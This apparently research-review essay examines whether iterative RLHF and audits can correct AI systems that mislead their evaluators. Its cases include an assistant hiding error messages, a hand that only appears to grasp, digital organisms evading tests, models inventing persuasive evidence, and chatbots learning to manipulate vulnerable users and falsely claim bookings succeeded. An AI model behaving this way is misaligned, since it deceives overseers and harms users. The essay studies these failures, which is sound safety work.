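But extra information helps only if it separates outcomes that differ in value. Lang and colleagues prove this limit with an example of three outcomes, adapted here to the installer. The assistant can fail visibly, leave a dummy file that looks like the finished program, or do the real installation, which usually works but occasionally fails in plain view. Raters can't tell the dummy file from the real program, so no way of giving ratings leads to the real installation. If they prefer the appearance of a finished program to a visible failure, the assistant learns to leave the dummy file, because it never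 fails visibly. If they prefer the visible failure, the assistant learns to fail. Showing raters ten more screens of log doesn't change this unless one of them shows whether the file works.

Developers could also leave what raters see unchanged and correct for it in the training software. Emmons gave Filan the example of a screen that swaps red and blue. Software that accounts for the swap can infer that a rater who seems to prefer blue really prefers red. In general, the software would need an accurate model of what raters believe when they see any given log. Lang and colleagues show that small errors in this model do only limited damage, provided that the ratings contain enough information to recover the true values.

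The ratings often don't contain enough information for this correction. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the ratings give only an average value for the two cases. The software may then assign far too high a value to succeeding with the messages off. Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF had failed. It found the best behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the first in the table above, the assistant kept hiding errors.

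They also mention mixing many cheap ratings based on a partial view with a few expensive ratings based on a full view. This is in effect an audit, and audits provide the best formal argument that iterative deployment can correct misleading behaviour.

### What random audits can establish

Suppose that a model misleads in a share q of its outputs and that its behaviour doesn't depend on whether anyone will audit them. The developers pick n outputs at random and have someone determine the truth about each. The share of misleading outputs in the sample is then an unbiased estimate of q, which means that it is right on average however subtle the deception is. The probability that the sample contains no misleading output at all is

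(1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of outputs show the behaviour, 100 audits miss it 37% of the time and 300 audits miss it only 5% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 audits to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. These numbers are practically the same whether the system produces a hundred thousand outputs or a billion, so a modest number of audits can cover a very large system.

In the two-group example, an audit of 50 randomly chosen outputs would correct the impression that the incident count gave. All 50 would have been deceptive before the repair and about 25 after it, which is close to the true improvement of 50%.

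The assumption that audits don't affect the behaviour is plausible because the model doesn't intend to mislead evaluators. Developers can rely less on this assumption if they audit records of ordinary use, since the model produced those outputs before anyone chose which to examine.

Audits could remove deception as well as measure it, if developers use the verdicts in training. Suppose honest work scores 6, undetected deception 6.5 and detected deception 1. Correctly auditing slightly more than one output in eleven would then make deception score worse on average than honest work, even if ordinary raters caught none of it. Switching to a new trick wouldn't help the model, because a correct audit would expose that too. Tasks the model can't do would need far more auditing. If an honest admission of failure scores only 2, developers would have to audit about 82% of outputs or reward admissions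 more.

All of this depends on auditors being able to establish whether an output was misleading. If they recognise only one misleading output in five, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.2%, and 300 audits will find no misleading outputs 55% of the time. If they share the raters' blind spot completely, auditing more outputs makes the estimate more precise but does not correct it. Getting a correct label is fairly easy for an installation, where the auditor can run the program, but may be impossible for a research claim that no available expert can check.

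The audit must also sample the inputs on which the behaviour occurs. Suppose an assistant fakes half of its long jobs and these make up 2% of its use, so the overall rate of faking is 1%. A random sample of 300 outputs from real use will include about six long jobs, about three of them faked. A sample of 300 short test tasks will include none, so the audit will miss the faking even if its labels are perfect and the assistant has no intent to mislead. An audit can likewise miss behaviour that appears only with a few users if its sample leaves them out. Developers who suspect where the behaviour occurs can sample more heavily there, but then they are relying on their suspicion as well as on the mathematics.

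### What the models leave out

Both the threshold calculation and the theorem assume that training finds the highest-scoring behaviour. Emmons acknowledged to Filan that the paper doesn't analyse how training would reach it. Real training stops earlier, and the models don't specify how much optimisation it would take for the most effective misleading behaviour to appear.

The model also idealises the rater. Lang and colleagues concede that real people don't calculate expected values over everything that might have happened, but they regard their assumptions as generous to RLHF, since they expect practical problems to be at least as bad. The model may be too harsh in one respect, because its rater never learns, whereas a person who discovers one hidden failure will read the next silent log differently. Filan pointed out that a rater who thinks deception is likely ends up with an assistant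 that overjustifies, while a rater who thinks it very unlikely ends up with one that deceives, so the rater is wrong in both cases. Lang and colleagues don't work out whether the rater would arrive at accurate beliefs after repeated rounds of rating and retraining.

The models are weakest on relocation. In the CUDA example, the assistant has only six possible courses of action, and Lang and colleagues list them all, so anyone proposing a repair can check it against every one. The developers of a language model have no such list and can check a repair only against the misleading behaviours they already know about.

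## Case reports of misleading behaviour that was patched

Developers fix the trick they have found and then see what further training produces. The results differed in three published cases, which involved a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp things, a population of self-copying programs that passed a test they should have failed, and a summariser that copied its sentences from the source text.

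### The hand in front of the object

The robot hand described at the start had to grasp a ball, and people judged its attempts from a camera's view. A flat image shows an object's direction clearly but its distance much less clearly, so a hand between the camera and the ball can look much like a hand around the ball. Hovering in front of the ball is presumably also easier to learn than grasping it, since it requires no contact or grip.

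OpenAI repaired the evaluation by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge. The theory of partial observation supports this kind of repair, because the lines let evaluators distinguish two outcomes that used to look alike.

The account is three sentences long, with an animation. It omits how often the hand only appeared to grasp the object before and after the repair, whether it went on to grasp the object properly, and whether another misleading behaviour appeared. Someone watching a short clip might still approve of a hand that rests against the object at the right depth without gripping it, and the white lines would not reveal the difference.

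Wentworth uses this case as a warning in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, while OpenAI presents it as a problem that a visual aid addressed. Both readings are fair, but the trick was unusually easy to notice. It happened in an experiment, where a second camera angle is easy to add and the simulator already holds the exact positions of the hand and the object. Nobody was relying on the robot while the trick went unnoticed.

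More ratings of the same kind would probably not have helped, although they do help with faults that people can see. Christiano and colleagues trained an AI to play the video game Pong using only feedback gathered at the start, and it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. People can mark down such a rally when they see it, but without the white lines they would have approved each new clip of the hand.

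### Programs that stopped copying themselves when tested

The clearest case of relocation involves no human raters. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve computer programs. One of them, Charles Ofria, wanted to study how digital organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. Digital organisms are programs that copy themselves with occasional random mutations and compete for computing resources. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. Faster replication would have confused the results, so Ofria tried to prevent it.

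Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment to measure how fast it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and let the others stay in the population.

Replication rates held steady at first but then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to halt when they received those inputs, so they appeared not to replicate during the test, but replicated quickly once back in the main population.

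He repaired the test by drawing its inputs at random from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test. If it passed the test, it could then replicate faster than its parent.

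Testing each mutant more often would have reduced this problem but not removed it. An organism that performs the task half the time would pass ten independent tests only about once in a thousand attempts, but one that performs it a tenth of the time would pass all ten in about 35% of attempts and still gain a little speed.

Ofria's next fix worked. He tracked replication rates along each lineage and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors.

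These organisms had no minds, but they survived because their test results were misleading. That makes them a very clear case of deception without intent, with a test program as the evaluator. They also contradict the optimists' premise that a system without intent behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking. The constant inputs made the test distinguishable from their normal environment, and selection favoured programs that responded to the difference. Further mutation and selection, without any planning, were enough to get past Ofria's first repair.

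The ending is more encouraging for optimists about iterative correction, since two repairs were enough. The second worked because Ofria measured replication rates in the population itself instead of in a separate test. But he could do this only because replication rates are easy to measure. Doing the same for a chatbot would require knowing which of its answers to ordinary users were true.

### Other repairs in digital evolution

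Lehman and colleagues describe further cases in which researchers closed a loophole and let evolution continue. In most of them, the programs exploited a scoring formula or a simulator rather than a person's judgement, so these cases are less direct evidence about deception, but they show what can happen after a fix.

| Goal | Trick | Repair | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated creatures that jump high | Standing still as a tall tower, which put the centre of gravity high up | Score the height reached by the block that started lowest | Creatures with a long pole for a body toppled over and swung the foot of the pole into the air |
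| Networks that learn which objects are poisonous | Eating every second object, because food and poison alternated | Present the objects in random order | The problem went away |
| Low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | Putting all the atoms at the same point | Change the physics model to forbid this | The new arrangements broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration |
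| A repaired version of a faulty sorting program | Returning an empty list, which counted as sorted | Change the scoring or forbid certain behaviour | The method eventually produced improved programs |

Randomising the order of the objects worked immediately because it removed the pattern the trick depended on. The new jumping score replaced one imperfect measure of jumping with another, and tall creatures exploited that too. These cases suggest checking whether a repair removes what made the trick possible or only stops rewarding one version of it.

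### The summariser that copied whole sentences

The third case is closer to how developers train chatbots. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used RLHF to train a language model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Labellers chose the best of four summaries at a time, and the researchers collected up to 60,000 of these choices during training. The resulting model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, although it was good at skipping irrelevant introductions. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news, which the researchers found worrying.

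Ziegler and colleagues offer two interpretations. One is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. Labellers were told to penalise inaccuracy, but their instructions included nothing against copying. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries and found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. On this interpretation, the summariser did what the instructions rewarded, and it is doubtful that it misled anyone.

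The other interpretation is that labellers were taking a shortcut. It is very easy to check whether a summary copies the text, so labellers who mainly checked for that could work quickly. The researchers missed this because they trained on labels almost immediately and often discovered a drop in label quality only after a run had finished. The agreement rates fit this explanation. On Reddit posts, labellers chose the same summary as one another 46% of the time but the same one as a researcher only 38% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. Researchers agreed with one another 61% of the time. The samples were small, but this pattern would be expected if labellers shared a standard that the researchers did not.

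*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how many of the same researchers then changed the labelling. They sent out comparisons in large batches, which left time for quality checks between rounds of training. New labellers completed paid training and stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what they understood from each one without seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest labellers.

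After these changes, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Labellers now chose between two summaries instead of four, so the figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones, but the gap between labellers and researchers had closed.

Training then resumed with the improved labels and several successive reward models, and the heavy copying did not return. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of neighbouring word pairs in a summary that appeared in the same order in the Reddit post. The overlap was 46% for their larger model, compared with 49% for a model of the same size trained only to imitate human-written summaries. For their smaller model, RLHF raised the overlap slightly, from 49% to 53%.

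### Did better labelling stop the copying?

The new labelling may not have been the main reason copying fell. Ziegler and colleagues had already cut whole-sentence copying to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news, even with the old labelling, by starting RLHF from a model trained on human-written summaries. Stiennon and colleagues also started from such a model, and their models were larger.

Under the old labelling, however, labellers still preferred the copying model to the one that copied less, 80% of the time on Reddit posts and 74% of the time on news. They had some reason to, because the model that copied less wrote accurate summaries for only 11 of 30 Reddit posts and 20 of 30 news articles. Training harder on those labellers' preferences might well have brought the copying back.

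People's judgements of a very crude summary, the opening sentences of the text, provide better evidence about the labelling. Under the old labelling, people preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. Under the new labelling, this kind of copying did poorly on Reddit posts. The researchers had also filtered out some of the worse human-written summaries, which probably explains part of the change.

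On news articles, however, the new labellers still preferred the first three sentences. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases where this preference was especially strong and found the labellers' explanations sensible. In 13 of them the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. Some of what had looked like bad labelling in 2019 may therefore have been a fair judgement of bad reference summaries, in which case penalising copying on news articles would have addressed the wrong problem.

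No obvious new deception replaced the copying, but the summaries became longer, and labellers tended to prefer longer summaries. That preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. Adjusting for length reduced the larger model's advantage, but people still preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time. The reward model was more biased towards length than people were. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the improved version only about 65% of the time, compared with about 76% for people. Training could exploit that difference, but people comparing the summaries might notice.

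### What the repairs needed

| | Grasping hand | Digital organisms | Summariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator lacked | A clear view of depth | Varied test inputs, and later a measurement of replication outside the test | Training and supervision in judging overall quality |
| What the repair required | Lines added to the scene | New inputs, then continuous tracking of lines of descent | Thousands of labeller hours and much of the researchers' time |
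| Whether training or evolution continued against the repair | Not reported | Yes, after both repairs | Yes, with several reward models |
| Whether another trick appeared | Not reported | Yes, after the first repair | No clear case |

The repairs took different amounts of effort mainly because some missing information is harder to obtain. A simulator already contains the depth of every object, whereas judging a summary carefully takes a trained person's time. Stiennon and colleagues recognise that even the summariser was a fairly easy case, because anyone can check a summary by reading the original. In all three cases somebody could find out what had happened, so they don't show what repair can achieve when that is impossible.

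Improbably good results also helped people notice the misleading behaviour. Ofria saw replication rates rise when they should have stayed flat, and Ziegler and colleagues saw their model beat human writers 96% of the time. In the jumping experiment, some scores improved almost tenfold after the repair, and the researcher learned why by watching the creatures. A process without intent does not try to keep its scores believable, which helps anyone looking for deception. But a trick that raises the score by only a few per cent would attract less attention.

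Ofria's organisms show that misleading behaviour can disappear during a test, or return in another form after a repair, without intent, but they can't establish how often either happens. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a collection of "greatest hits". A repair that worked the first time makes a dull story, so the collection probably has too many cases in which the behaviour returned in another form. But it also leaves out any trick that nobody noticed. Estimating the true rate would require a record of every repair and an audit of outputs that had raised no suspicion.

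## The human-subject study of RLHF sophistry and its failed replication

Nobody counted how often the grasping hand misled people. Counting requires outputs already marked right or wrong, and people who judge them without seeing the marks. Wen and colleagues ran such an experiment on language models before and after RLHF, using about 150 hours of human evaluation. They reported that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing but barely improved correctness. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, published their paper in 2025. In 2026 it published a critique by researchers who had fixed one part of the experiment and got the opposite result.

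### The tasks and the people

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Wen and colleagues cut each question down to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of difficult coding problems, and the model had to solve each one in Python.

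Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The researchers first trained them to imitate human examples and then applied RLHF. They did this twice for the reading task, with different reward models. They trained the "general" one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts, and the "task-specific" one on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions. For programming, the proxy reward was the pair of simple tests described in the opening section.

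Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork judged the reading answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They had the passage on screen and three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had started with 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, and dismissed those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. Evaluators earned more money for accurate verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice.

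### More approval, mostly for wrong answers

Each task used 250 questions. Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, but the evaluators' verdicts did.

| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
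| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators who made more mistakes after RLHF | 76% | 71% | 90% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. The increase therefore can't come from the trained model failing on different questions.

Approval can also rise harmlessly, when people reject fewer right answers, but by a rough check of the published figures, this explains almost none of the increase. If correctness stays exactly the same, approval rises by the extra wrong outputs people accept minus the extra right outputs they reject, while mistakes rise by the sum of the two. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and mistakes by 14.4, so practically all the new approval went to wrong programs. With the general reward model, people accepted about eight more wrong answers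 per 100 outputs and rejected about one fewer right answer. With the task-specific one, they accepted about eleven more wrong answers and rejected about five more right ones.

The evaluators didn't put less effort into checking the RLHF version either. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers from both versions. They spent slightly longer on the programs from the RLHF version, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them.

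There are still reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. Evaluators rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection, so a wrong answer that moved people from "unsure" to "probably right" counted as a new false positive. The programming result also depends on only ten people, and its p-value was 0.049, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. Both reading runs had a p-value of 0.003.

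### How the wrong answers became convincing

The reading model already invented evidence before RLHF, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and some of its arguments began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more persuasive. For example, both versions chose the same wrong answer to a question about what redirecting funds to open-access journals could achieve. The earlier version made general remarks about publishers saving money, while the trained version made up a quotation full of figures for economic returns. An evaluator agreed with the trained version, citing the statistics. The trained model also quoted real fragments of a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even people who checked the quotation.

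RLHF changed wrong programs in a different way. Before RLHF, they typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards they could pass all three to five tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the evaluator accepted only the trained model's, although it passed 26.8% of the full test set and the earlier model's passed 58.3%. The trained model's wrong programs also had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions (small named pieces that a reader can check separately). Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests.

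The trained model also wrote fewer lines that would obviously crash on unusual inputs. That is an improvement in itself, but evaluators often looked for such lines first, so they had one less clue that the rest of the program was wrong. Wentworth's software executive had the same problem with the dashboard.

### Training on the right answers instead

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, based on the correct option for reading and the full set of tests for programming. People then judged 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness went up this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had under the proxy rewards.

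This is partly unsurprising for the reading task, because the training rewarded the choice of option and ignored the argument. The arguments therefore stayed unconvincing, and people often answered "unsure". The programming comparison is more informative because the training rewarded the whole program in both cases, and the main difference was how many tests it had to pass. When programs had to pass the full set of tests, evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the facts better.

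That is good evidence for the optimists, because a better evaluation during training prevented most of the sophistry. But it is evidence about prevention, since the researchers trained with the better tests from the start and didn't retrain the model that had already learned to mislead people. Also, people with no time limit had already written the better tests.

A developer without such tests might hope to detect the deception from the model's internal activations. The probe from the opening section had scored 99.3% on a planted backdoor, so it would almost always rank a faulty program above a sound one. Its designers had built it by comparing the model's activations when a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", was followed by "no" and by "yes". Wen and colleagues replaced this simple probe with a small neural network and tried many settings, but even their best result on their own model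 was close to chance.

High scores may be misleading too. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ran published deception probes on harmless text, including sarcasm, games that ask for wrong answers only, and an actor rehearsing a deceptive line, and the probes often flagged it as deceptive. The probes seem to react to wording and framing, so a developer relying on one could miss real sophistry and investigate false alarms.

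### Stories that the model never read

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to extend the study but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reran the reading task with the general reward model and at first reproduced the published pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell.

Then they noticed that their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whichever answer was correct. An evaluator judging one answer at a time could hardly have seen this. Even before any RLHF, the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

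Chandna and colleagues found a likely cause in the code. During training, the software cut each story off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Some cutting was unavoidable because the Llama 2 model in the study could take in only 4,096 tokens at once, but the limit was less than an eighth of that. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still had enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o classified the shortened version as insufficient in 88.6% of training examples and 86.4% of validation examples. This check relies on a single model, but GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full text, so it could evidently do the task.

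The reward models did not get the story. They saw only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper never mentioned this. An appendix table lists no story among the reward models' inputs. But it also lists none for the model being trained, which did get part of the story, so few readers would have realised that the reward models got none of it.

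The threshold calculation predicts sophistry under these conditions because the model can't do the work honestly. The task made this worse by requiring the model to choose an option and defend it, without allowing it to say that the passage didn't contain the answer.

The programming task had a milder version of the fault. The software cut problem descriptions off at 384 tokens, which affected roughly a third of them, and limited the programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have favoured dense code, which would help explain why the programs became harder to read. They did not rerun this task, but they write that they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the result. If the comparison with the true reward used the same limits, then the limits alone did not produce the extra false positives.

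### What the repaired runs isolate

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the reading experiment. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts. They also used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons before answering, instead of having it justify an answer it had already given. The new instructions for the reward model described a system that marks which quotations match the story word for word.

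With all these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, whereas in the original study it went from about 52% to about 50%. The repaired model also chose fairly evenly between the two letters.

So many changes at once make it hard to say which one mattered, so the researchers ran an *ablation*, a rerun that undoes one change to see its effect. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the model's stories again and withheld them from the reward model.

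| Model and prompts | Story | Accuracy during RLHF | Reward up while accuracy goes down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortened for the model, withheld from the reward model | About 52% → 50% | Yes |
| New | Shortened for the model, withheld from the reward model | Stayed near guessing | No |
| New | Full for both | 49% → 72% | No |
| Original | Full for both | Not run | Unknown |

The two runs with the new model and prompts differ only in the story, and accuracy improved substantially only where the story was complete. So the missing text explains why accuracy didn't rise, but not why the original pattern disappeared, because the pattern was already gone in the ablation, where the text was still missing. The new model or the new prompts must have removed it, and Chandna and colleagues didn't test those separately. Their summary still attributes the original pattern entirely to the missing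 information, which is more than the ablation supports.

The run in the last row, with the original model, the original prompts and the full story, would settle the matter. Most of the stories wouldn't have fitted into Llama 2's context window. Chandna and colleagues argue that even Llama 2 would probably have stopped misleading the reward model if it could have read the stories, because being truthful would then have earned such high reward. That is plausible, but they infer it from a different model.

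The ablation is also weak evidence that sophistry was absent. Accuracy in the original run started near guessing and fell by only about two points. A small drop or no change in accuracy reveals little about how persuasive the arguments became. If accuracy stayed at 50% while the arguments grew more convincing, that would still count as sophistry. Only people, or a well-informed evaluator, could have determined whether the arguments grew more convincing, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

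They openly acknowledge that they examined one of the three training runs, on an academic budget that allowed one run at a time, each needing eight high-end processors for about three days. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial products trained on users' feedback. They dispute the size of the effect and the claim that it came from a standard training set-up.

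### Can real raters check long texts?

The original team disagrees that the missing information was a mistake. Chandna and colleagues report the team's explanation that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full text either. In a published reply, the team adds that people with limited time can't check long articles to verify every answer, so a reward model without the article simulates realistic supervision. It also says that popular training software commonly shortens texts and that many companies lack the computing power for long ones. The team points out that it never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded deception as such.

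Part of this is persuasive, because a 5,000-token passage takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read and the evaluators had three minutes. In one run they accepted about 70% of the wrong answers with the passage in front of them, so giving evaluators the relevant text evidently doesn't ensure that they are informed.

But a hurried reader can still search for a quotation or check a name, and a reward model without the story can't do either. The judges in the earlier research had other help, such as an opposing argument or a tool that verified quotations. The point about hurried raters also doesn't explain why the model in training should see only a tenth of the story, because a rater's lack of time limits which answers get rewarded, while cutting the model's text prevents it from finding the right answer.

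People did accept more wrong answers from those trained models, and faults in the training software do not invalidate that measurement. Gupta and colleagues, who include Fluri, distinguish evidence that a model behaves in some way from evidence that the behaviour affects people, and argue that the second kind usually needs human subjects. By that standard, Wen and colleagues have evidence that the critique lacks. The critique does weaken the inference from these models to ordinary RLHF. The reading experiment is best understood as showing what training produces when neither the model nor its evaluator can tell what is true. The programming result is better evidence about ordinary practice, since most problems were complete and the proxy rewarded at least some correct behaviour, but it is based on only ten students.

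Counting the letters revealed the problem immediately, whereas reading individual answers probably would not have, because each one came with a fluent argument. As with the improbable scores in the earlier case reports, simple statistics over many outputs may reveal what a careful reader of a single output misses. The check takes almost no effort, but someone has to think of it.

### An evaluator who sees everything but understands less

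Sophistry can arise even when developers don't withhold relevant text from the evaluator, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems and used a smaller, weaker model as the evaluator. The evaluator saw the whole problem and the full written solution. On its own, it would have answered about two thirds of the problems correctly. As training went on, the reward rose, accuracy fell, and the evaluator's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answer was correct.

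This pattern disappeared from the repaired reading experiment, but here missing text can't explain it. The evaluator lacked the ability to judge what it was shown. The study used no human evaluators, so it doesn't show that the same solutions would have misled people.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, another copy of the model in training, which was rewarded for persuading the evaluator that the solution was wrong. The evaluator stayed accurate for much longer. The trained model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers. More usefully, its accuracy stayed near its peak instead of declining, which matters to developers who have no answer key and can't tell when to stop training.

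The critic was supposed to expose misleading solutions, but in early runs it developed the same kind of fault. Its criticisms grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem because the evaluator favoured length. The researchers think such training will probably produce this result by default unless developers constrain the participants. Limiting criticisms to 150 words fixed the problem, but it also prevented some explanations that might have helped.

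### Studies of people who get help

Several later experiments gave human judges some form of assistance. They address the practical part of the dispute, which is whether people who can't check everything themselves can become informed enough.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims. Their accuracy improved by 6.9% when two AI systems argued opposite sides, but fell by 1.3% overall when a single AI adviser argued its case. Even with the debate, they were right only 70.1% of the time. The single-adviser setup resembles the reading experiment of Wen and colleagues, where people were given one argument for one answer.

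*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a larger gain on harder material, ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The study also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that increase was 1.0, so it provides no real evidence of a carry-over. Weaker AI judges did not improve in the same way, in contrast to the mathematics experiment and the COVID-19 study, where AI judges given human-like profiles reached 78.5%. Whether an AI evaluator can stand in for a person apparently depends a good deal on the task.

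Other kinds of help for evaluators have their own weaknesses. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested whether AI-written research guidance helped people answer questions outside their knowledge, and experts judged many of the guidelines unhelpful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and code. But AI critics sometimes invent problems, and an evaluator who learns to distrust invented criticism may start ignoring real criticism too.

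These studies measure how well people judge a fixed set of arguments. They don't show what a model learns when training rewards it for persuading those people. Debate might keep exposing wrong answers, or training might produce arguments that survive debate, as the overlong criticisms did at first. No one appears to have repeated the human half of the original experiment with a reward model given the story.

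### Where informing the evaluator is practical

For the reading task, the obvious repair was to give the reward model the full story, which was easy once the model could handle long texts. A reward model can process a 5,000-token story in seconds, without the boredom a human reader might feel. *ContextRL* (2026) found a similar benefit in a different setting. The study collected wrong answers that reward models had confidently passed as right, and the models identified more of them as wrong when given more reference material.

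Having people read everything would take more time, but it would be feasible. The reading experiment used 8,525 training questions. At 15 minutes each, one careful reading per question would take about 2,100 hours. That is many times the 150 hours that Wen and colleagues spent, but comparable to the thousands of labeller hours behind the repaired summariser. A person could also use one reading to judge several arguments about the same story. For programs, the equivalent is to run more tests, and the comparison with the true reward suggests that this works when the tests are good.

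In both tasks, evaluators could check the answer against a passage or a program's output. The people judging scientific discoveries had nothing similar to check against, and they were still wrong about 40% of the time after hearing both sides.

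## Training experiments that repair the feedback

Developers who train a chatbot on its users' ratings have no answer key or ready-made tests, so they must repair the feedback another way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried several repairs on chatbots that learned from simulated users and were surprised by how little the repairs helped. Other researchers got better results by showing evaluators the consequences of an answer or a critic's objections to it.

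### Chatbots that learn from a thumbs-up

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already gone through safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The top-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, usually ten of each out of 160. Training made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations and less likely to give replies like those in the thumbs-down ones. The updated chatbot then held the next round of conversations.

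The researchers built four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as gambling or stealing | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A request for a ticket or reservation, which the booking tool fails to make | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
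| Action advice | Doubts about whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | A political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The starting model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This is surprising because the method can only strengthen replies that the chatbot happens to produce. Small differences between mostly harmless replies must have been enough to start the process. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

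The booking assistant closely resembles the assistant that hid error messages. Its users can't see that the tool has failed, and they tend to give low ratings when the assistant tells them. Because the tool always fails, the assistant can never earn approval by making the booking. The threshold calculation predicts deception in such cases.

### Misleading two users in a hundred

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with a gambling problem presumably don't want encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into an exploitable group, who rated encouragement highly, and a group who rated sound advice highly. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice.

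The notes on exploitable users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the chatbot could learn whom to manipulate without those descriptions. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both groups, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for exploitable users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from what they wrote next. It made more mistakes, but 75% of its conversations with exploitable users were still harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

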